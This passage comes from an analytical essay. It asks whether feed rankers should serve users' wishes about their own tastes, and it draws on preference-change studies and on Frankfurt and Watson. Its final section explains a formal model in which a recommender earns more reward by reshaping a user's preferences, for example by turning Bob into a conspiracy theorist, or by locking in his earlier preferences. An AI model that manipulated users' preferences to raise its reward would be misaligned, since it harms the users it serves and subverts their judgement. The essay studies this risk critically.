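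For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits in themselves, and asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted them to change. The 800 were psychology students, according to *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019), a blog post about the paper. Both groups cared less about changing morally relevant traits, such as honesty and compassion, than about changing traits such as anxiety and productiveness. According to Beautiful Minds' *Why is the Self-Help Industry so Self-Focused?*, the strongest wishes included being less anxious, less depressed and less angry, and only about 9% of people prioritized becoming more compassionate.

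A ranker could do little with the wish to be less angry, though it sounds like Marta's. Suppose a man tells his feed that he wants to be less angry. The ranker could remove outrage clips, political news, or posts about his football team, or it could add videos of people meditating. If his landlord is making him angry, none of these changes will help much. He may also enjoy outrage clips because they let him vent, in which case removing them could make him angrier. His wish concerns a trait, so the ranker would need a theory of how each kind of post affects that trait before it could turn the wish into scores.

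A conversation could make such wishes more specific. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for representing people's values in AI systems, describes a hypothetical assistant that learns that a user who asks about health means "vitality and joy" rather than living as long as possible. In much the same way, the interviews that Popowski and colleagues used to build feeds established where a participant lived. But where someone lives has a definite answer, and the angry man may not know which posts make him angry.

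Sun and Goodwin also found that people generally wanted to improve most on the traits where they rated themselves lowest, but this was less true of moral traits. If tastes follow the same pattern, users who enjoy watching cruelty may be no more likely than others to wish they didn't. In that case, ranking by people's wishes would do little about the tastes that most worry everyone else.

### Wishes nobody expresses

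A ranker can't use even a specific wish if the user never expresses it. Brown quotes Jonathan Stray and colleagues (2022), who write that many users "simply don't see the value in engaging with" the controls platforms give them, so passive scrolling "remains the default". He adds that this applies to existing controls, such as the button for seeing fewer similar posts, and might not apply to a recommender that users can talk to.

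Some people may ignore a feed control because they have no wish about their feed. Others may have a wish but not expect the control to work, or not care enough to take the trouble. The number of people who use controls is therefore probably well below the number who have a wish.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) suggests how wide the difference can be. In its experiment with screen-time limits, 78% of participants set binding limits. (The match with the personality figure is a coincidence.) The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), a later policy paper by the same economists, reports that there were 1,933 participants and that those with access to the limits could set a separate daily allowance for each app. The tool was on their phones and did what it promised. People who join an experiment on their social media use may be unusually interested in controlling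 it, so the figure for all users would probably be lower. Still, the contrast with the neglected buttons suggests that many people will use a control if it is easy to find and clearly works.

The limits concerned only how much people used an app, though, and people can want to use an app less without wanting to like different things. A participant who capped Instagram at half an hour did not say what she wanted to see in that time. Showing her calmer or worthier posts because of her limit would be a guess about what she wanted. Putting her favourite posts first might serve her better, because she could finish sooner.

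Another part of the experiment is more relevant to tastes. For three weeks, some participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. They still used social media less after the payments ended, and the economists infer that social media are habit-forming. This is some evidence that a taste can weaken when a person indulges it less, as Marta hopes her liking for the clips will if she sees fewer of them. But the participants cut their social media use overall instead of swapping one kind of post for another, and a person may use an app less while enjoying it as much as ever.

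*Digital Addiction* found signs that people pay little attention to how their habits form and only partly recognise their self-control problems. In its model, those problems account for 31% of social media use. People who don't notice a taste growing are unlikely to have a wish about it, so the lack of a wish is weak evidence that they approve. Some people with no apparent view might quickly form one if a platform showed them how their viewing had changed over a year.

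### Asking for opposite things

Setting a limit on oneself seems to be stronger evidence of a wish than answering a survey, because it means giving something up. Economists call such limits commitment devices and often treat demand for them as a sign that people know they will be tempted. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption in a study of gym attendance with 1,248 people. The researchers offered contracts that let people restrict or penalise themselves over how often they went, with no chance of gaining money.

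Carrera and colleagues offered people contracts to go to the gym more often. Many signed up, and they did exercise more. But the researchers also offered contracts for going less often, which few people could have any reason to want, and about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. Taking a contract was only weakly related to whether a person had trouble keeping to plans. When the researchers made people more aware of that trouble, demand for the contracts fell, although it should have risen if people wanted them as protection against it. Carrera and colleagues attribute the take-up partly to people misjudging what the contracts were worth to them and partly to mistaken beliefs.

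The contradictory gym contracts don't imply that half of the 78% who set phone limits were also confused. Most of them kept their limits for weeks, when someone who had agreed carelessly could have given up. The fall in their screen time is weaker evidence that they wanted the limits. The gym contracts also changed behaviour, even though many people took contradictory ones, so phone limits could reduce screen time even for people who never clearly wanted them.

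If so many people accept a contract that can cost them money without clearly wanting it, even more will probably do the same with a free slider. A platform could measure this by copying the gym experiment. It could ask one random group of users whether they would like to enjoy outrage clips less, a second group whether they would like to enjoy them more, and a third group both questions some days apart. If many people in the third group agreed to both, a single yes from Marta would be weak evidence of what she wants. The platform could instead offer "more", "less" and "about the same" in one question, as suggested earlier for a new version of the study by Khambatta and colleagues. That would prevent people from agreeing to both, but it wouldn't prevent careless answers.

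John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that offering people a way to commit themselves makes them better off if they fully foresee their own weakness, but may make them worse off if they foresee only part of it. Someone who underestimates how much help they need may choose a penalty too mild to change their behavior, and then pay it. Marta might similarly ask for a feed without any clips, find it dull after three evenings, and move to an app that has no such settings. Her loss would be small if she could change the setting at any time.

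### How long a wish lasts

Ashton and Franklin write that second-order preferences "are more stable than preferences", which can change from moment to moment. If so, a platform could ask Marta once and rely on her answer for a long time. But they report no measurements of their own. They support the claim by citing *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's book about how to make decisions when one's values may change.

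They do give the example of a fast-food restaurant, which may change what a person wants to eat at that moment but won't change her preference for being healthy. This is plausible, but being healthy is a goal, and on the strict definition wanting to be healthy is a first-order preference. The second-order preference would be a wish to enjoy salad or to stop craving chips, and that could easily come and go while the goal stayed the same. Marta might want to be a well-informed, even-tempered person for decades and change her mind every month about whether outrage clips stand in the way. Broad wishes probably last longer than narrow ones, which is a problem for a ranker because it can only use the narrow ones.

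Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a major experience, such as chronic illness, can change even a settled wish. For example, a person who used to wish she didn't love silly videos may stop minding after months in hospital.

Testing the claim would require asking the same people at least twice about their tastes and the tastes they would like to have, then comparing how much each set of answers had changed. According to *Motivated Attitude Change*, a University at Buffalo summary of DeMarree's research, people sometimes succeed in changing their own attitudes, but the gaps between the attitudes they have and the ones they want often persist. Part of the reasoning is that gaps would be rare if people could close them easily. That explains why gaps are common, but a single survey can't distinguish a population in which half the people keep the same wish for years from one in which everyone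 picks up and drops wishes every few weeks.

There is also a statistical reason to expect that measured wishes will look unstable. In the Ohio State survey, a wish is the gap between two answers, and such a gap is usually less reliable than either answer. Reliability here means the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions when nothing has really changed. If the two answers vary about equally from person to person, the standard formula is:

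Reliability of the gap = (average reliability of the two answers − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

In the Ohio State data, actual and ideal attitudes had an average correlation of 0.70. Suppose each answer had a reliability of 0.85, which would be good for a single question. The gap between the two answers would then have a reliability of (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, so half of the variation between people in the size of their wishes would be noise. If each answer had a reliability of 0.80, the gap's reliability would fall to 0.33. A platform can avoid some of this noise by asking about the gap directly, as DeMarree and colleagues did at Stanford. Wheeler and DeMarree say early results suggest this method predicts later outcomes better, though they want more evidence.

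How long a wish needs to last depends on what the ranker does with it. If the ranker only lowers the scores of clips, a wish that lasts a week is useful for a week. If the ranker steers people, the wish has to last until the steering is complete. In the earlier examples, steering Marta took 17 sessions on the fast route and 50 on the slower, gentler one. At one session a day, that is about two and a half weeks and seven weeks. If 5% of people dropped such a wish each week, about 12% of those on the fast route and 30% of those on the slow route would no longer want the change by the time it was complete.

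Nobody knows how quickly people drop such wishes. If, for illustration, 5% of people dropped theirs each week, a platform that wanted at least nine out of ten of its recorded wishes to be current would have to ask again every two weeks, and most users would soon get tired of that. If only 1% did, asking every ten weeks would be enough. Surveying a few thousand users repeatedly would be enough to estimate the rate.

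### Wishes that the question creates

When a platform asks Marta which tastes she would like to have, she may not already have an answer. Brown cites the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) for the view that people construct some preferences only when somebody asks about them. In Brown's example, the lawyer who would rather paint might have become frustrated with her career only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. Brown doesn't think this discredits her wish, and he seems right, because a question can prompt a person to think about something she should have thought about long ago. But a survey in which half the respondents report a wish doesn't show that half of them had one before being asked.

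A constructed answer also depends on the situation in which someone constructs it. Franklin and colleagues note that people often settle conflicts among their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how the issue is presented. Wheeler and DeMarree describe a liberal Catholic whose politics pull her towards a more favourable view of legal abortion and whose religion pulls her the other way. Whatever view she holds, part of her would like a different one, and the view she says she wants may depend on whether she has just come from church or from a party meeting. In one of their studies, DeMarree and colleagues tried to create a wish within a single session by telling some participants that people who disagreed with them about taxing junk food had desirable qualities. The design makes sense only if a few favourable sentences about such people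 can affect which attitudes participants want.

DeMarree and colleagues found that people with larger gaps between their actual and desired attitudes felt more conflicted, and their attitudes matched their behaviour less closely. They cite earlier research in which people with mixed feelings gave answers that depended more on context. So the users whose clicks are the worst guide to their wishes may also be the users whose answers vary most from one survey to the next. A platform could survey them several times before doing anything drastic, but it can't assume that a survey will correct the errors in click data.

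If a platform asks people which tastes they want, some answers will reflect what they feel they should say or want. The surveys of desired attitudes asked separately about the attitude a person would ideally like and the one she feels she ought to have. The two answers were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.81 in the Ohio State survey. In an additional study, 107 Stanford students also reported which attitude to capital punishment they desired, with no mention of "ideal" or "ought". This answer followed the ideal about twice as closely as the "ought", but it followed both. For the man whose family despises homosexuality, the difference between what he would ideally like and what he thinks he ought to like may be the whole problem, and a platform would have to ask him two questions to see it.

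Vanity could push the answers either way. Sun and Goodwin's participants could have made a good impression by saying they very much wanted to be more honest and compassionate, and mostly they didn't. But wanting to become more honest implies that one isn't very honest now, so weak wishes to improve morally could also come from vanity. People who knew the participants wanted them to change in similar ways, but by less, which suggests that the participants weren't just trying to look good. People wouldn't want a platform to ask Marta's friends about her feed, but researchers could ask them with her consent.

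Marta may also answer differently on a quiet Sunday morning than while scrolling her feed late at night. When people think fairly abstractly, they seem more likely to act on the attitudes they want to have, according to Wheeler and DeMarree. Someone watching a furious customer scream at a waiter is probably not thinking that way. The design of the phone limits favoured choices made in calm moments, because people set the limits in advance and usually couldn't cancel them at once.

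Most people would say the Sunday answer is the better one, and usually it probably is. Franklin and colleagues object that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they cite research in which emotional decisions were sometimes more consistent than unemotional ones. A man might tell a survey that he wishes he enjoyed serious documentaries, then realise while laughing at something stupid with his brother that he doesn't wish it at all. A platform could ask each user in both calm and emotional moments. If Marta says on Sunday and again in the middle of the clips that she would like to enjoy them less, the platform has good reason to believe her. If she says it only on Sunday, the platform could rank the clips slightly lower and ask again later, but it shouldn't start steering her.

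### Guessing instead of asking

Since few users will answer many questions, platforms will be tempted to work out people's wishes from their behaviour. But Franklin and colleagues, citing a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann, point out that an observer can't learn from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it without making assumptions about what she ought to want or do.

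How often someone watches a clip doesn't by itself show how much she values it. Suppose the chance that Marta watches a clip depends on how much she values it multiplied by how reliably she acts on her values. The product is 2 if she values the clip at 2 and her reliability is 1, or if she values it at 4 and her reliability is 0.5. It is also 2 if she values it at −2 and her reliability is −1, meaning that she consistently does what she would rather not. She would watch equally often in all three cases. To choose between them, an observer has to assume something about her self-control, and that assumption determines his answer before he looks at the data. Edelman and colleagues make a similar objection to economists' attempts to clean up revealed preferences, for example by ignoring choices made under addiction. Someone still has to decide which choices those are, and can't do so from the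 choices alone.

Acts of self-restraint, such as muting a favourite account, may be weaker evidence of these wishes than they appear. Carrera and colleagues studied an unusually clear act of self-restraint and found that it was only weakly related to whether people had trouble sticking to their plans.

Suppose a platform has trained a model on such acts, and the model detects 80% of the users who wish they enjoyed outrage less and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. These would be good results for a hidden attitude, but the reliability of a flag also depends on how common the wish is. If 38% of users have it, as with the students' wish about Wal-Mart, 71% of flagged users have it. If 13% of users have it, only 37% of flagged users do, and if 5% have it, 17% do. If the wish is rare, a platform that acted on these flags would mostly be correcting the tastes of people who had no complaint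 about them.

A language model might do better with a few statements from each user. If Marta writes that she wishes she enjoyed outrage clips less, the model can apply this to thousands of posts she has never seen, but it has to decide whether the wish covers satire, a football manager's tirade, or the angry investigation she said she didn't mind. Edelman and colleagues argue that a person could be asked to make endlessly many comparisons, so anyone who wants to learn her values must choose very few of them, and needs some idea of what values are like to choose well. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, for example, one has to ask about cases where honesty conflicts with kindness. For Marta, the useful question might be whether she would rather come to enjoy a furious but accurate report or a calm but trivial one.

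When her statements don't cover a case, the model will probably rely on what people who write such things usually want. That would bias its guesses towards the tastes people feel they ought to have, such as more science and less gossip. The error would be hard to notice, since few users would object to being credited with such tastes. The ashamed man could lose videos he enjoys without having asked for that.

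The models that Khambatta and colleagues trained missed people's ideal ratings by about 25 points out of 100. The nonzero gaps in the Ohio State survey averaged about a quarter of the scale. The comparison is rough, because the surveys covered different things and errors in predicting a person's actual and ideal ratings might partly cancel out. But if wishes about posts are about as strong as wishes about exercise and Wal-Mart, an error of that size could easily hide a person's wish or make it look like the opposite wish.

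A platform could still use these predictions to decide whom to ask, and about what. If as many as 13% of users have the wish, the model above would flag about 28% of users. More than a third of those flagged would say yes when asked, compared with about one in eight users chosen at random. Marta would be asked about outrage clips instead of cooking videos, and the ranker would not act on the prediction until she answered.

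## If preferences can be judged by higher preferences, where does the judging stop?

Suppose the platform has asked Marta several times, on quiet Sundays and in the middle of the clips, and she always says she would like to enjoy outrage less. She might find that wish priggish and want to be rid of it, which would be a third-order preference. She might then decide that mocking her own scruples is a bad habit and want to stop, which would be a fourth-order preference. Ashton and Franklin accept such higher-order preferences in a footnote. A preference about a preference is itself a preference, so there can be any number of levels.

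Any judgement Marta makes about her tastes can itself be judged from one level up. This regress of levels is easy to confuse with the regress of authority, which concerns why a higher-level preference should represent her at all. Suppose Marta had her wish about outrage but no opinion of that wish. The levels would end at two, but one could still ask why the wish represents her, when her liking for clips is just as much hers. If the answer is that she endorses the wish, one can ask the same about the endorsement.

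Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, an essay in a student journal, traces the confusion to the word "higher". A second-order desire is higher than a first-order desire in that it is about that desire. Frankfurt also needs it to have more authority, which the definition doesn't provide. Peeters quotes the philosopher Ralf Stoecker, who called this "glaring favouritism with respect to the higher parts of the soul".

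### Watson's objection

In 1971, Frankfurt tried to explain how an unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. He argued that by forming a second-order volition, the addict makes one of his conflicting desires "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other.

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order volitions, having them but not caring which of them wins. Nothing rules this out, because a second-order volition is itself a desire. Watson argued that adding one to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". If Marta wants to watch a clip, also wants to read a report, and wants her desire to read the report to win, she has three desires instead of two. Two of them now favor the report, but that doesn't mean she identifies with them.

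Watson's alternative distinguishes desires by their source. Some arise from a person's judgement about what is worth doing, and others arise regardless of that judgement. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in the injury but wants to inflict it anyway. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good and defensible life. She acts freely when these values determine what she does.

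On this view, higher-order desires are by-products of judgements about what is worthwhile. If Marta judges that it is worth knowing what is happening to her city's water, she has a reason to read the report, and the same reason makes her want to act on her desire to read it. A higher-order desire deserves special weight only when it rests on such a judgement.

Watson also answers the regress of authority. Marta can disown any desire and still have a point of view from which she disowns it. She can reject a value too, but only on the basis of other values she keeps, and if she rejected all of them she would have no point of view from which to reject anything. So it makes no sense to ask why her values as a whole should represent her.

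This helps less than it seems to, because it protects only Marta's values as a whole. She could disown any particular value tomorrow, including the one behind her wish about outrage, and a platform records only particular wishes. Watson also grants that a person may have more than one standpoint and face conflicts that she can't resolve. He calls the idea that most people have a coherent plan of life "something of a fiction".

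Watson's account helps a little with the man who is ashamed of enjoying videos by gay couples. Watson describes someone who was brought up to think divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it, although he no longer sees any justification for staying married. His aversion comes from his upbringing and feels like a moral judgement, but it is not one of his values. If the ashamed man would not defend his shame in a calm moment, a platform that followed Watson would have grounds for discounting the wish it produces. If he would defend it, Watson's account supports the wish. Watson gives an example of a man like this, who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them.

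For a ranker, following Watson would mean asking Marta why she wants to enjoy outrage less, and giving her answer more weight than the wish. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar proposal for AI systems in general. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for these but should not be the target.

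### Frankfurt's three replies

Frankfurt anticipated this regress. In the 1971 paper he wrote that only common sense and "perhaps, a saving fatigue" prevent a person from forming desires of ever higher orders, and that someone who did so endlessly would tend to destroy himself as a person. But he thought one could stop without being arbitrary. His example is a man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can properly reply that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment is decisive and "resounds" through all the higher levels.

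This fits ordinary experience, since most people who are sure of what they want feel no need to consult a higher level. Watson replied that a decisive commitment is either an arbitrary refusal to go on or something other than a higher-order desire. If it is something else, the commitment settles the matter without any higher-order desire, and a person could just as well commit herself directly to reading the report. Watson seems right. Decisiveness also shows only how firmly someone has stopped, and people can be very firm about a passing enthusiasm.

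In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that his earlier wording was "terribly obscure" and, as Peeters recounts, offered an analogy with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the sum forever, but she may reasonably stop once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person may stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict and expects none. By deciding in favor of a desire at that point, she makes it fully hers.

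This reply gives a reason for stopping, which the earlier one did not, but its analogy has a weak point. Repeated checks of a column of figures agree because there is a correct total to find. If Marta asks herself what she wants on three Sundays and gets the same answer, that shows her wish is stable, but not that it represents her any better than her equally stable enjoyment does.

Critics mostly attacked the idea of deciding. David Velleman compared it to what Freud's patient known as the Rat Man did. The patient both loved and hated his father, but he acknowledged only the love and pushed the hatred out of his picture of himself. Velleman argued that this attempt, not the mixed feelings, made him ill, and that Frankfurt recommends much the same to anyone with conflicting desires. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person who rejects a desire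 in his sense remains aware of it. The answer is fair, but a milder form of the objection remains. Marya Schechtman has objected that overly rigid self-control can keep people from being themselves. If Marta decided that her laughter at a clip was an intruder, she might understand herself worse than before.

In Frankfurt's last attempt, "The Faintest Passion" (1992), identifying with a desire no longer requires a decision. A person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no tendency to change her condition. She need not approve of the desire or form any belief about it. Because satisfaction isn't an additional attitude, it gives a higher attitude nothing further to endorse, so the series of levels stops there.

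The drawback is that satisfaction now looks much like not caring. Peeters, following another critic, Christian Rostbøll, asks how a state that requires a person to do nothing can involve reflection on oneself. Velleman points out that depression and boredom also leave people with no inclination to change. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the account fails because it still depends on the person's attitudes to her own desires, and proposes a more objective test. By contrast, *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that many critics wanted moral foundations that Frankfurt never meant to supply. On this reading, he wanted to describe how people can avoid being passive about what they care about. But the paper also argues that he neglects how people interpret themselves and put their inner lives into words.

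Frankfurt's 1971 paper also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He seems to be satisfied in the 1992 sense. A person who had scrolled through outrage for ten years and no longer minded would be satisfied too, and a platform that stopped asking about higher preferences once users were satisfied would find many satisfied users.

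### Ideal conditions are chosen too

Some philosophers stop at the second level by definition. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis defines valuing something as desiring to desire it, and a value as whatever people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis doesn't claim here that the second level is a person's real self, so Watson's objection to Frankfurt doesn't apply in the same way. But the definition gives a ranker little help in deciding which level to use, because Lewis also asks which conditions are ideal. Even if desiring to desire settles what valuing is, the question about conditions brings the higher preferences back.

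Many fields define a person's true interest by what she would prefer if she were well informed, under no pressure and able to take her time. Franklin and colleagues argue that these requirements are themselves second-order preferences, because they express a view about which of a person's preferences deserve trust. A devout user might trust a wish that came to her in prayer more than one she reached by weighing evidence, and a poet might trust the wish he had while drunk. A platform that counts only calm and informed wishes rejects both views about how to judge wishes, probably without noticing.

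Watson's "cool and non-self-deceptive moment" is open to the same challenge. He had a good reason for the condition, since a strong desire can convince a person that its object is worthwhile, and that conviction can end when the desire does. But someone still has to prefer "cool" as a standard. Lewis and Watson can defend their conditions by argument, and may well do so convincingly, but they can't claim that the conditions involve no preference about preferences.

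Consistency is another example. Franklin and colleagues observe that people seem to want their ethical views to be consistent, and they classify this as a third-order preference. Engineers tend to assume a similar consistency, because conflicting wishes are awkward to compute with. But wanting consistent ethics doesn't imply wanting consistent entertainment. Marta might be happy to want calm on weekdays and a shouting match on Friday nights, and a ranker that averaged the two would satisfy neither wish.

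### Marta's conflicting wishes

The levels become a practical problem when Marta's second-order preferences conflict. She wants to enjoy outrage less, but she also wishes she were less squeamish about political anger, because she stops paying attention whenever people shout at a public meeting and suspects that she misses things as a result.

With L at 0.5 and Marta's wish about outrage at −1, the earlier re-weighting formula gives the waiter clip a score of 0.45, the friend's photo 0.55 and the long report 0.60. Another item is a video of residents shouting at the water board about their brown tap water, which someone has cut down to the shouting. It has engagement 0.5, outrage 0.8 and political anger 0.9. If Marta's wish to be less squeamish is set at +0.6, it adds 0.27 to the video's score, while her wish about outrage takes off 0.40. The numbers are again invented.

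| Stopping rule | What the ranker does | Video's score | Place among the four posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at level two | Adds up both wishes | 0.37 | Last |
| Climb only when wishes conflict | Asks which wish should win | 0.77 or 0.10 | First or last |
| Stop where she holds no further wish | Keeps asking, then falls back on engagement if she has no answer | 0.50 if she has no answer | Third |
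| Return the conflict to the user | Shows her both wishes and the video | Whatever she decides | Whatever she decides |

Stopping at level two requires no more questions, but here it gives a perverse result. The video is the only one of the four posts that might help with her squeamishness, yet it ranks below the waiter clip, which neither wish favours. In the sum, a conflict between two considered wishes looks the same as mild indifference.

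If the platform asks about higher preferences only when second-order preferences conflict, it avoids most questions. The waiter clip requires no question, because only one wish bears on it. Frankfurt gives this rule some support when he remarks that people form desires above the second order especially when their second-order desires conflict. If Marta says that facing political anger matters more to her, the video moves from last place to first. Her answer is a third-order preference, and she may never have had it before the platform asked. She might also give a different answer next month, so the platform should use this one only to settle this kind of conflict.

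A ranker that stops judging when Marta has no further wish comes closest to Frankfurt's 1992 account, but it can stop before she is satisfied in his sense. Suppose she is asked which of her two conflicting wishes should win and says she has no idea. The judging stops because she has no further wish, but Frankfurt would not call her satisfied, because she is still inclined to change something. The ranker still has to put the video somewhere. Setting both wishes aside for this video leaves it at 0.50, which reflects how little she has decided. The rule also can't tell whether she has no further wish or is tired of being asked.

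When the conflict is returned to Marta, she can rewrite her wishes instead of ranking them, as climbing would require. On seeing the video, she might realise that she dislikes the waiter clip because it offers the pleasure of despising a stranger, while the residents have something to be angry about. Her instruction might become "no clips that exist to humiliate someone, but angry meetings are fine if I can see what the anger is about". A ranker that reads written instructions could apply this, and would probably rank a longer recording of the meeting above the version cut down to the shouting. Watson's advice also helps here, because Marta's reasons for the two wishes are compatible even though the wishes seemed to conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how people's preferences develop as they use AI, similarly suggests that systems help users deliberate when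 their preferences at different levels conflict.

The case is harder if Marta wants to enjoy outrage less only because she is squeamish about anger of any kind. Becoming less squeamish would then remove her reason for minding the clips, so her wish to be less squeamish is in effect a judgement on her wish about outrage. Her slider settings would be the same either way. The ranker could find out only by asking her whether she would still want to lose her taste for the clips if anger no longer bothered her.

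### When another question is worth asking

A ranker has to order posts within a fraction of a second, so the judging always stops somewhere. Its designers have to decide how much to ask people beforehand and what to do when the ranker has no more answers to use. One sensible test is whether a higher preference could change the order of the posts. Suppose Marta suspects that her wish about outrage is a little too strict. If she softened it from −1 to −0.8, the waiter clip would score 0.54 and the friend's photo 0.56, so the clip would stay below the photo. The clip would move up only if the strength fell below 0.75. If the platform has no reason to expect so large a revision, it doesn't need to ask her. With the meeting video, her answer moves the post from one end of the list to the other, so the question is worth her time.

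*Constructive Alignment* offers a different stopping rule that allows some conflict to remain. It considers what each layer of a person's preferences would choose on its own and measures how far those choices differ. One measure it suggests is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in bits is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If Marta's taste alone would pick clips over reports 90% of the time, and her wish alone would pick them 20% of the time, the divergence is about 0.40. If her taste weakened until it picked clips 60% of the time, the divergence would fall to about 0.12. The proposal adds up these figures over time and limits how much disagreement the system may cause.

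A limit of this kind spares Marta from resolving everything, which seems humane. But the measure of disagreement is symmetric, so it would also fall to zero if she gave up her wish and came to accept picking clips 90% of the time. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that restoring coherence may require revising the lower-level goal so that it supports the higher commitment again. This assumes that the higher level has authority, which a measure of disagreement can't establish.

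### Does the regress matter to a ranker?

A platform can rank content by higher-order preferences even if there is always a higher level to consult. Any rule for when to stop will be somewhat arbitrary, like the closing date of an election, but a platform can choose among rules by comparing their drawbacks. If it asks Marta only when her answer would change her feed, shows her how it resolved the conflict and lets her reverse the decision, stopping one level too early will do little harm. The choice of rule still matters because it can put the same video first or last, so Marta should be able to see which rule the platform uses.

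The regress of authority is more damaging. Brown claims that a person's second-order desires make up who she really is, but neither the hierarchy of levels nor Frankfurt's replies convincingly explain why those desires have this role. The earlier argument that Marta has a better claim than the platform to decide how her tastes change doesn't fill this gap by itself. It favours Marta over the platform, but it doesn't show why her second-order desires should outrank her liking for clips, which is also hers.

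A feed that changes people raises the question of which tastes Marta should have next year. Her wish about her own tastes carries more weight here than her liking for clips, because only the wish is an opinion on that question. When the question is what she would enjoy tonight, her liking has at least as good a claim. By the same reasoning, a third-order preference matters when the question is which of her wishes should prevail, and adds little otherwise. Each level has authority only over the questions it is about, and this doesn't depend on finding a true self. A critic could reply that Marta's enjoyment is at least evidence about which tastes would suit her. That is true, and it is a reason for a ranker to keep counting her enjoyment.

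The idea that wishes reveal the true self may also be appealing partly because of the examples used to support it. According to a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, people tend to see a desire as foreign to someone's true self when they think the desire is bad. Cases like heroin addiction therefore can't show that second-order desires matter, and the post recommends using desires that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Marta's taste for outrage has the same problem, since most readers will be glad to see it go. A stricter test is a man who is easily moved by videos of refugees but wishes he were harder. Few people would call that hardness his true self, but his wish has the same form as Marta's. A platform that served her wish and refused his would be relying on its own view of which tastes are good.

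## Can the ranker shape the wishes it is meant to serve?

A platform that follows Marta's wishes is allowed to change her tastes in the ways she has asked for. If it can also change her wishes, it can get her permission for almost any change. Ashton and Franklin concede that although obeying people's second-order preferences makes manipulation harder, a recommender could still aim to change those preferences and "thereby legitimately change" the tastes they are about. They leave open how easy that would be.

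Suppose that after a year on the app, Marta no longer wishes she enjoyed outrage clips less. She says so when the platform asks, and it sends her more of them. She may have decided on reflection that her old wish was priggish, the feed may have gradually weakened it, or she may have dropped it for reasons unrelated to the feed. Her answer alone wouldn't show the platform which of these happened.

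### A model in which the judge can change

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions move the world between states, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function stays the same throughout, so the system can change the world but not the standard for judging it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

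M = (S, Θ, A, T, R)

S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she judges what the system does, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. R(s, a, s′ | θ) is the reward that a person in state θ would give when action a takes the world from s to s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Since T includes changes in θ, the system's actions can change how the person scores them.

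In the main example, Bob is either his natural self or a conspiracy theorist. In each session, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural self. Natural Bob rates the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Conspiracy Bob rates the theories at +100 and being left alone at −100. If each session is scored by Bob's ratings at the time, the totals are as follows.

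| Sessions | Total if the system always shows him conspiracies | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Once there are more than two sessions, the highest total comes from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the figures, even if right, do not prove that Bob is better off this way, because adding up the scores assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, which nobody has shown. Natural Bob could also lower his rating in proportion to the number of sessions to outweigh his later self's ratings. Conspiracy Bob could then raise his own rating, and neither would have any reason to stop.

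### Which Bob should judge?

The totals in the table are what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Two obvious alternatives let the Bob at the start or the Bob at the end judge every session. With H for the number of sessions, the three totals are:

Real-time = sum over t of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | θₜ)

Initial = sum over t of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | θ₀)

Final = sum over t of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | θ_H)

Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over a long period come close to maximising real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Maximising final reward gives a recommender an even stronger incentive to influence people. Changing what Bob wants earns reward after a single session, because Bob approves once he has changed.

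Initial reward looks safest, because the system gains nothing by changing Bob to win his approval. If he starts as his natural self, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then returned to his natural self and wanted the theories to stop, the best policy under initial reward would be to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

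Optimizing for initial reward can even cause the kind of change it seems to rule out. Another of their characters, Derek, wants above all to be a poet but would hate a poet's life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would later rate each step at −10. Marta may likewise wish she were someone who follows water-board meetings and then discover that she dislikes being that person.

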